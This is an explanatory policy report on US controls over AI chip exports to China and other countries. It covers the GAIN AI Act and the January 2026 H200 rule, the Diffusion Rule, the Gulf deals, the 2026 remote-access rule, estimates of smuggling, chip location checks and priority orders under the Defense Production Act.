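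The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a companion bill from Michigan Republican John Moolenaar and Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, differs slightly from the Senate version. Its notice period is 15 calendar days, and it has no confidentiality clause. It also gives preference only to American buyers who accept the terms on offer. The Senate version lacks this condition, so an American buyer might demand a discount and then complain that the seller had ignored its request.

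### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would make foreign expansion easier for some American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips abroad without certain licenses, as long as it kept ownership and control of them and did not send them to a country of concern. To qualify, a company would have to protect its chips against theft and diversion and show every year that it was complying. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of it.

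The company also could not put a majority of its computing performance (TPP) outside the United States. A company with 600,000 H100-equivalents in the United States could have up to 600,000 abroad. To add another 100,000 in Norway, it would first have to add 100,000 at home. Because the limit applies to TPP rather than the number of chips, a company that kept its older chips at home and put its newest ones abroad could break it even with most of its chips in the United States.

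This exemption would most benefit large cloud companies that build in many countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. They would gain both easier exports and a better place in Nvidia's queue.

The Senate version of the exemption may contain a drafting error. It waives license requirements under sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the export rules, while the House version names 742.6 and 744.23. BIS's main licensing policy for AI chips is in section 742.6, so the Senate version might leave in place much of the requirement it is supposed to remove.

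### From allies to China only

An earlier version of the GAIN AI Act, which senators attached to the annual defense bill in 2025, also covered sales to allies. A chipmaker with unfilled domestic orders could have had trouble selling to Germany or Japan as well as to China.

The later bill would affect far fewer sales. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips under license, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. By contrast, about 22% of the world's new AI computing power went to countries other than the United States in the first half of 2026. Narrowing the bill answers much of the criticism that it would drive friendly countries to Huawei. But it weakens the priority the bill gives American buyers, because a chipmaker that could not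 sell to China could send the same chips to the Emirates without offering them to Americans first.

The bill's sponsors range from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. They want to help American buyers and slow China's AI industry. Nvidia and several think tanks say buyers faced no shortage and that the bill would hurt chipmakers abroad. Negotiators left the measure out of the final defense law in December 2025, and Congress has not passed either of the separate bills.

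Banks has since made more progress with a simpler bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. He got it into the Senate's next defense bill in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The ban would apply even if no American buyer wanted the chips. By December 8 the House's defense bill contained it and two other export control bills, neither of them the GAIN AI Act, and Congress was on track to pass all three within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

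### The January 2026 rule

The Trump administration adopted its own home-first test when it decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026 and have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at about 20,900, and Nvidia's B300 is far above it.

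The seller has to certify, with supporting data, that:

- there is enough of the product in the United States, and the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- making the chips will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there.

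The certificate also covers security. For example, the buyer cannot be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China, which makes them subject to the 25% tariff. An application without the certificate faces a presumption of denial, which is slightly less strict than the automatic refusal in the GAIN AI Act.

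The condition on foundry capacity covers only the factories that make processors, so it may miss the most important shortage, which is in memory. The condition on delays helps to fill this gap because it applies whichever part is scarce. A seller would break it by using memory for H200s and delivering an American customer's B300s late as a result.

The rule and the bill also differ on who counts as a domestic buyer. The bill favors American companies wherever they plan to put the chips, while the rule protects customers of any nationality in the United States. If Microsoft wanted chips for a data center in Ireland, it could use the bill's right of first refusal, but the rule would not protect its order. A Saudi company buying chips for a data center in Texas would count as a domestic customer under the rule.

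Case-by-case review is available only for users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

### What BIS approved and what China received

Chipmakers asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover H200s and MI325Xs. The approved chips come to at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Under the 50% limit, the sellers would need to have shipped almost 1.8 million chips to American customers to send the approved number to China, and 6.8 million to send the full 3.4 million.

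AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The four account for 31% of the approved chips, and the Pentagon classes all of them as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed national security. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's definition of a military user, so being on it does not automatically rule out a license.

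Far fewer chips have arrived in China than the U.S. has approved. The released records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reuters found no deliveries by May, and only small ones had followed by mid-August. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but it did not explain why.

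Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If an H200 costs $25,000, the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October would pay for about 96,000. Sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue and would add fewer than 40,000. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. If the sales figures are more accurate, the exports took much less computing power from American buyers than the estimate of 600,000 implies.

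The small number of deliveries is poor evidence that the American test is strict, because BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that sellers asked to export and Beijing then restricted imports.

### One sale under both tests

Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 100,000 H200-class chips to a company in Shanghai. (The figures here are invented.) It has already shipped 900,000 of them to American customers and 300,000 to China. An American lab has ordered 50,000 newer chips that use the same memory. The chipmaker normally delivers such orders in six months, but this one will take nine.

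Under the GAIN AI Act, the chipmaker publishes a notice. A cloud company asks for 35,000 chips and a group of universities for 5,000, and both sign contracts and pay deposits within 15 business days. A startup asks for 20,000 but cannot raise the money. That leaves 60,000 chips for Shanghai. But the lab's order is running three months late, so the chipmaker has a backlog and cannot complete its certificate. BIS must refuse a license for the 60,000 chips, even though no American buyer is able and willing to take them.

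Under the January rule, the chipmaker does not have to publish a notice. It first checks the 50% limit:

(300,000 + 100,000) ÷ 900,000 ≈ 44%

The sale is within the limit, so the result depends on whether it would delay American orders. If the chips are already in a warehouse, selling them does not make the lab wait longer. If the chipmaker still has to make them, it would use memory that could have gone into the lab's chips.

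| Situation | Chips BIS could license under the GAIN AI Act | Chips BIS could license under the January rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's order late, chips already in stock | 0 | 100,000 |
| Lab's order late, chips not yet made | 0 | Probably 0 |
| Lab's order on time, no other backlog | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The last row assumes that the chipmaker can also supply the cloud company and the universities on time from later production. The bill is stricter than the rule because any backlog for a comparable chip blocks the sale to China. Under the rule, a backlog matters only if the sale would make it worse.

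### Why the 50% limit favors old chips

The 50% limit is loosest for chips that have been on sale for a long time. The January rule counts everything a seller has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch, so the limit can rise but never fall. BIS measures it in TPP, but for a single model this gives the same result as counting chips. Three more invented cases show the effect:

| Chip | US shipments since launch | US shipments in the past year | Total exports to China allowed |
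|---|---|---|---|
| On sale for three months | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| On sale for two years | 1,200,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| No longer sold in the United States | 2,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the last case, the seller could send China a million chips in a year when American customers received none. A limit of half the past year's American shipments would instead allow China 50,000 chips in the first case, 250,000 in the second and none in the last.

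This makes some sense because American buyers usually want the newest chips, so old ones in a warehouse may be worth little to them. But newly made chips of an old design still use scarce parts. When memory is the main limit on production, making a million H200s for China would leave other buyers with about 1.2 million fewer H100-equivalents, even though the sale would be within the 50% limit. Only the conditions on delays and foundry capacity could prevent the sale.

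The limit also applies to each chip model separately, so a seller with several eligible chips can sell up to the limit for each. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, has a limit of zero because no American customers bought it.

### Would American buyers place sham orders?

An American company could try to block a sale to a Chinese competitor by requesting chips it did not need. The GAIN AI Act would require BIS to write rules on when a seller could go ahead with the sale despite a request that was made in bad faith or that the buyer did not complete in time. A non-refundable deposit would be one solution. With a 10% deposit, a false request for 10,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost the company $25 million.

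The backlog condition would be easier to abuse. An order can count even without a deposit if it states the quantity, price and delivery time in normal commercial terms. An order for a few hundred chips that the seller could not deliver on time might hold up a sale of 100,000. BIS could reduce the problem by counting only orders with a deposit or by ignoring very small ones, although a court might find that such limits went beyond the bill's wording. Honest buyers who over-order during a shortage would also inflate the backlog.

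Even a genuine purchase might not add to American computing power, because neither version of the bill requires the buyer to install the chips in the United States or use them promptly. A cloud company could use its right of first refusal to buy chips and then put them in Malaysia, if the export rules allowed it.

### Can anyone check the certificates?

Only the chipmaker knows all its orders, delivery dates and plans for using scarce parts. The bill also requires it to predict the effects of a sale a year ahead, and it is hard to tell whether a wrong forecast was an honest mistake.

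Officials could still check chipmakers' certificates. The bill provides for record-keeping rules and penalties for false statements, and the January rule lets BIS confirm certificates by any method it considers appropriate. BIS could compare a certificate with the company's order book, its contracts with memory suppliers and its statements to investors. If a chipmaker told BIS that no American buyer was waiting but told investors its products were sold out, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

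The public has much less information. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips in an autumn quarter when it was short of supply for other customers. The sales and the shortage could both be consistent with the January rule if the H200s came from old stock, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The main public record of the licenses exists because a committee chairman, Brian Mast, used his legal power to release it, and by then the approvals were at least five months old. BIS could publish total American shipments, approvals and deliveries for each chip model without naming customers, which would at least let outsiders check the 50% limit.

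### How much delay would first refusal cause?

The notice and purchase periods add up to at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, if an American buyer asks on the last day. Making an AI chip takes much longer, so a seller could publish its notice while the chips were still in the factory. Even if it waited until they were finished, holding $2.4 billion of chips for six weeks at an interest rate of 10% a year would cost about $28 million, or a little over 1% of their value.

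A backlog of American orders could delay a sale for much longer, since the seller would have to clear it first. In 2026 that could have taken more than a year. Supporters would see this delay as the purpose of the bill. For a Chinese buyer it would be close to a ban, but it could end or return as supply changed, which would make it hard for chipmakers to plan production for China.

CSIS fears that the paperwork would slow deliveries to Americans too. The later bill makes this less likely, because a chipmaker would need the certificate only for sales to countries of concern and would not need a license for domestic sales. It would still have to track American orders closely, but a company that plans its supply years ahead presumably does this already.

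### Is it protectionism?

Giving American buyers first choice would help American AI companies and hurt their foreign competitors. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid bans and quotas on exports, with exceptions for national security and critical shortages of essential goods. The United States could justify limiting exports to China on security grounds more convincingly than limiting exports to Germany or Japan, so the earlier version of the bill would have been harder to defend. It would also have given the Netherlands and South Korea a reason to put their own buyers first for lithography machines and memory.

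The later bill is closer to an ordinary export control, since advanced chips bound for China already need a license. But its purpose is still partly commercial. If an H200 is too dangerous to sell to the Chinese military, it is still too dangerous when every American customer has enough. A home-first test is useful for sharing out chips that the government is willing to sell, but it cannot replace a decision about which chips are safe to sell.

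### Could a Chinese company's American subsidiary come first?

The Senate bill would probably give foreign-owned US companies the same priority as American-owned ones. It gives first refusal to "United States persons" without defining the term, but it would become part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which counts any company organized under US law as a US person, even if its owner is foreign. A Delaware subsidiary of Tencent could therefore ask for chips on the same terms as an American startup. The January rule has a similar gap because it protects customers in the United States regardless of who owns them.

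Congress may want this for subsidiaries of companies in friendly countries. Samsung's American operations employ people and pay taxes in the United States, and the US government can inspect their data centers. A Chinese-owned subsidiary would also need a license to move its chips abroad. But its parent might still be able to use them remotely to train models, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

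Congress could fix this by extending a limit already in the bill. Companies from countries of concern can own no more than 10% of a "trusted" American company, and the same limit could apply to anyone using the right of first refusal. BIS would then have to trace ownership through funds and holding companies, as cloud operators must already do under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

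## How do export licenses and government deals limit foreign buyers?

The United States does not cap the number of AI chips that most countries can buy. A German or Japanese company can usually buy them without a license. Buyers in the Gulf need one, and most buyers in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, have needed one since November 2026. Companies headquartered in China need one wherever they want to put the chips. Smugglers and foreign cloud companies have helped Chinese firms get around that requirement, and the main American measures of 2026 are meant to stop this.

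### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country. It then sorted buyers into three groups:

| Where the buyer has its headquarters | Treatment |
|---|---|
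| 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | No license needed for use in these countries, if the buyer promised not to pass the chips on |
| Most other countries, including India, Poland and the Emirates | BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached its cap |
| Countries under US arms embargo, including China, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse |

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million units of combined TPP for 2025 through 2027. In H100s, with a TPP of about 15,800 each, that comes to:

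790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Fifty thousand H100s need about 70 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. By the end of 2025, xAI alone had more than ten times the computing power of 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States security assurances. A single buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

Large data center operators could avoid the national caps by applying for trusted status, which came with its own limits. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, an American company with this status could put no more than:

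- 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States;
- 25% outside the United States and the allied countries;
- 7% in any single country outside that group.

Google, for example, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It could have had 2.5 million of them abroad, including up to 1.25 million outside the allied countries and 350,000 in the Emirates. After reaching the Emirates limit, it would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each additional chip it sent there (0.93 ÷ 0.07).

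The 50% limit would probably have changed little, because American companies already kept most of their chips at home. The 7% limit would have mattered more, because it would have stopped any one Gulf state from becoming a major base for an American company. Emirati companies could also apply for trusted status in their own country. The White House said that status would let a company buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

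The rule would also have required developers to get a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, about the size of the leading training runs in 2025. It exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that chip companies and allied governments had also protested. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, and the delay caused a problem with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

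### The Gulf deals

The week BIS dropped the rule, President Trump was in the Gulf negotiating much larger chip sales. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centers in the Emirates would get the rest.

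If these were all Blackwell chips, they would equal about 1.25 million H100s a year, more than all the AI chips that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The American companies' share would be about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. The five hyperscalers together owned about 14 million at the end of 2025, and the Diffusion Rule would have let them put 7% of that, also about 1 million, in the Emirates. A single year of deliveries under the deal could have used up that limit. The limit would have risen as the companies grew, but probably not fast enough to allow the same deliveries every year.

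In return, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Matching the planned five-gigawatt campus would cost about $220 billion at $44 billion per gigawatt. This investment would help American companies if they were short of money or buildings. In a chip shortage, though, the operators of the matching American site would have to compete with other buyers for chips, while the Emirati site used some of the supply. The Emirates also agreed to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

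Saudi Arabia's deals are similar but less specific. In May 2025 its state-backed AI company, Humain, announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia GB300s, with several hundred thousand chips to follow over five years. That November it raised its plans to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some for data centers in the United States.

The deals do not create a legal right to chips. Exporters still need licenses for the Gulf, so BIS can approve shipments in small steps and withhold the next one if a buyer breaks its promises. The licenses that became public by the end of 2025 were far smaller than the headline figures:

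| Buyer | License | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for the Emirates | 21,500 A100s or their equivalent, under Biden | About 7,000 |
| Microsoft, for the Emirates | GB300s equal to 60,400 A100s, September 2025 | About 19,000 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 | About 88,000 |
| Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s, November 2025 | About 88,000 |

The three Emirati licenses cover about 9% of the chips that the UAE could import in one year under the reported deal. The true share was higher because BIS also approved sales to other American companies operating there in October 2025. The Commerce Department said G42 and Humain would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

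Microsoft had installed the chips from its earlier licenses by November 2025, and deliveries have probably grown a great deal since. Epoch AI projected that G42's Stargate UAE would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. That is nearly three times as many as G42's first license allowed, so most of the chips would need other licenses. BIS does not routinely publish licenses or deliveries, so outsiders cannot easily tell how closely either side is keeping to the deal.

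The deals give the American government more bargaining power than the Diffusion Rule. It can ask each buyer for investment or a break with Chinese suppliers, and change the terms later. The deals are also less predictable for buyers, because a Saudi company has to wait for a political decision, whereas a Polish company could look up its country's cap under the Diffusion Rule.

### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

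Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule rewrote that part of the regulations, so when BIS decided not to enforce the rule, exporters were unsure whether they still needed the license. Some sellers apparently treated the requirement as suspended.

BIS closed this opening after a year, on May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that it would enforce the requirement. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) cites a chip industry source who estimated that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through it. If they shipped 200,000 and all were Blackwells, the chips would equal 500,000 H100s, or about three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The shipment estimate comes from one anonymous person, but even half that amount would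 matter for China's AI companies.

The guidance affected only new shipments. Data centers could keep using the chips they had, and suppliers could keep servicing them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export and so did not need a license. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule still does not require a license for the rental itself, but does require one for the chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to serve Chinese-headquartered companies above the threshold of 12 million units of TPP.

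In export law, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so avoiding awkward questions is no defense. The license requirement can also apply long after the sale. If a Thai data center buys chips for local customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese developer, its owner needs a license for the change of use. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

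The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers in any country, and its restrictions depend on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A site in Germany therefore needs a license if enough of its computing power goes to Chinese companies. Johnson instead describes the restricted data centers as being in countries under US arms embargo.

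The rule's second main part requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Shipments to American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports them, which Stan says it must do monthly. The two parts work together as follows:

| Owner and location of the data center | Main customers | License needed for new chips? |
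|---|---|---|
| German company in Frankfurt | German companies | No |
| German company in Frankfurt | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Malaysian companies | Yes |
| American company in Johor | Malaysian companies | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Johor | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes |
| American company in Abu Dhabi | Emirati companies | Yes |

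In Johor, the rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones even when both serve the same customers. It therefore favors American firms abroad, although its stated purpose is to prevent diversion. It does not require them to keep any chips in the United States, whereas the Diffusion Rule's ratios would have.

The threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents, or roughly one megawatt of equipment. That is tiny next to a frontier cluster, but it is enough for useful work. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need:

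4 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (760 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 11 weeks

A Chinese company might also spread its chips across many sites, each under the threshold. To prevent this, the rule adds together data centers that are linked and share work as one system, but it counts unlinked sites separately. ByteDance would need about 120 unlinked sites to replace its Malaysian cluster of about 90,000 H100-equivalents. Those sites would be adequate for running finished models but poor for training a large one.

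The rule's strictness will depend on BIS's decisions, because the agency will review applications from data centers serving Chinese companies case by case, with no presumption of denial. Data centers that already serve such customers must get a license by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for operators that plan to keep buying Nvidia chips but much weaker for those that already have all they want. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals could be challenged.

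The rule also covers chip designers. Factories that make or package advanced processors have to presume that certain chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to the license requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from TSMC through a design firm in, say, Singapore.

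BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers on November 18 to comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

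Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that projects relying on Chinese AI customers are now at risk. If those customers leave, some of the chips meant for Malaysia may go to American buyers. Data center operators could also find other tenants, since AI computing power is scarce almost everywhere.

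The rule took effect before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which was also unusual.

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress may soon put tighter export limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8, and it includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

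The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would change little at first, because BIS already refuses licenses for chips that fast by default. But the ban would prevent a president from relaxing that restriction without Congress, as Trump did with BIS's policy on the H200.

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same limits. It would affect American chip buyers only indirectly, by keeping China dependent on foreign chips for longer.

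### How many chips are smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods, one based on how chips leave legal channels and the other on how many are for sale in China.

Chips are typically diverted to China when a company outside China orders servers, the manufacturer ships them legally, and brokers send them on. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least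 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Suppose 160,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total would be 640,000 if they were a quarter of the trade, but only 200,000 if they were 80% of it. Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

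Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise them and some talk to reporters. Epoch AI's resale method multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it used ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 118,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, the total is about 144,000. Epoch AI's final estimate for 2024 is 169,000, because it also uses the diversion evidence and allows for a few very large vendors. Over both years, the resale method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

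The two methods agree well, but the combined interval is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is above the lower end of either method's estimate (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale) because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, so a high draw from one could offset a low draw from the other. Averaging does not remove errors that both methods share, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

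The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents gives only limited support to the estimate from Epoch AI's resale method, because both build on the same 2024 study by CNAS.

Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, about as fast as the world's AI computing power grew. But it replaced only part of what Chinese companies could no longer buy. Nvidia said in 2023 that China usually provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. Nvidia chips made up about 60% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of those Nvidia chips, they would have received about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as smugglers brought in. Both American controls and Beijing's own import limits contributed to this gap.

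Sellers and inspectors could catch more smuggled chips. Brokers charge up to twice the manufacturer's price, enough to pay for front companies and false paperwork. CNAS found in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS therefore relies heavily on chipmakers to check their customers, although chipmakers profit from the sales. Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed has drawn particular attention. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports scrutiny of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

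### Is renting safer than selling?

Some people would rather let Chinese companies rent chips abroad than buy them. An American or allied owner can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access in a crisis, whereas a smuggled chip stays in China until it wears out. If rental is legal, Chinese companies also have less reason to pay smugglers.

A customer can copy the results home, which weakens this argument. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia can download the weights in hours and keep the model even if its access is later cut off. Rental is therefore easier to control when the customer is running models for users than when it is training one. The November rule exempts recommendation systems but otherwise treats training and inference alike.

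Operators also have to find out who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent chips through a firm in a third country that hides who owns it, much as smugglers buy chips through front companies. But a large training run uses many chips at once for weeks, so an operator that checks for such runs should usually notice them.

### Location checks

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away:

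(2 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km/ms = 200 km

A server in Singapore could use reply times to check whether chips that should be in Johor, just across the border, are actually there. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip could not appear closer than it was.

Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025, so the idea is technically realistic. With regular checks, Nvidia might have noticed missing chips at a company like Megaspeed much sooner than by counting servers. A smuggler could disconnect the chips from the internet, but the chipmaker would notice the missing replies. A more skilled smuggler might extract a chip's key and put it in another device near the server, so the key has to be very hard to extract.

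Location checks would not prevent remote rental, because the rented chip is where it is supposed to be. They would also miss most chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install the software. This second problem would shrink quickly if every new chip had the feature, since most of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old.

The main objection to built-in controls is commercial. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia replied that they did not. The company has argued that such controls would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. A check that only reports a chip's location is less intrusive than one that can switch the chip off, but foreign buyers may still worry that location checks will lead to shutdown controls. Buyers with the most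 to hide would have the strongest reason to switch to Huawei once it has chips to spare.

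## Can a government order chipmakers to serve it first, or buy its own supply?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government make Nvidia fill a government order before any other. The government cannot make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more chips, so the law can get it chips sooner but cannot increase the supply. The act's main powers will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends them. Governments can also buy computing power like any other customer, but the large public projects planned in the United States and Europe would each have less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 2.

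### How a rated order works

By law, a supplier must fill priority-rated orders before its ordinary orders. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* describes two ratings. Orders rated DO rank equally with each other and go before unrated orders, while orders rated DX go before both. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO, and keeps DX for a few of its most urgent programs.

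The buyer marks the order with its rating and a delivery date, and adds a signed statement that the order is "certified for national defense use," as CustomsMobile reproduces the wording. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order and cannot charge more than it would for a similar unrated one. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. The act protects suppliers that obey it from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

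The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) then requires the supplier to put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. If the Pentagon hired a private AI company to train a model under a rated contract, the company could put the rating on its order for the necessary chips. The Commerce Department can also allow ratings before the main contract exists. In deciding, officials consider whether the item has a long lead time, as AI chips do, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

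### One order for 100,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon gives Dell a DO-rated order for servers containing 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. (The order is invented.) The rating would pass down the supply chain like this:

| Supplier | Must it obey? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dell, in Texas | Yes | Dell builds these servers first |
| Nvidia, in California | Yes | Nvidia supplies Dell before its unrated customers |
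| TSMC's Arizona factory | Yes | It makes any processors for the order first, but they still go to Taiwan for packaging |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea | No | The Pentagon can ask for priority under a 2023 arrangement, which is not binding |
| TSMC's factories in Taiwan | No | Nvidia can only ask |

The order loses its legal force at Nvidia's foreign suppliers, but for 100,000 chips this hardly matters. The chips equal about 250,000 H100s, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million in 2026:

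250,000 ÷ (23 million ÷ 365) ≈ 4 days of output

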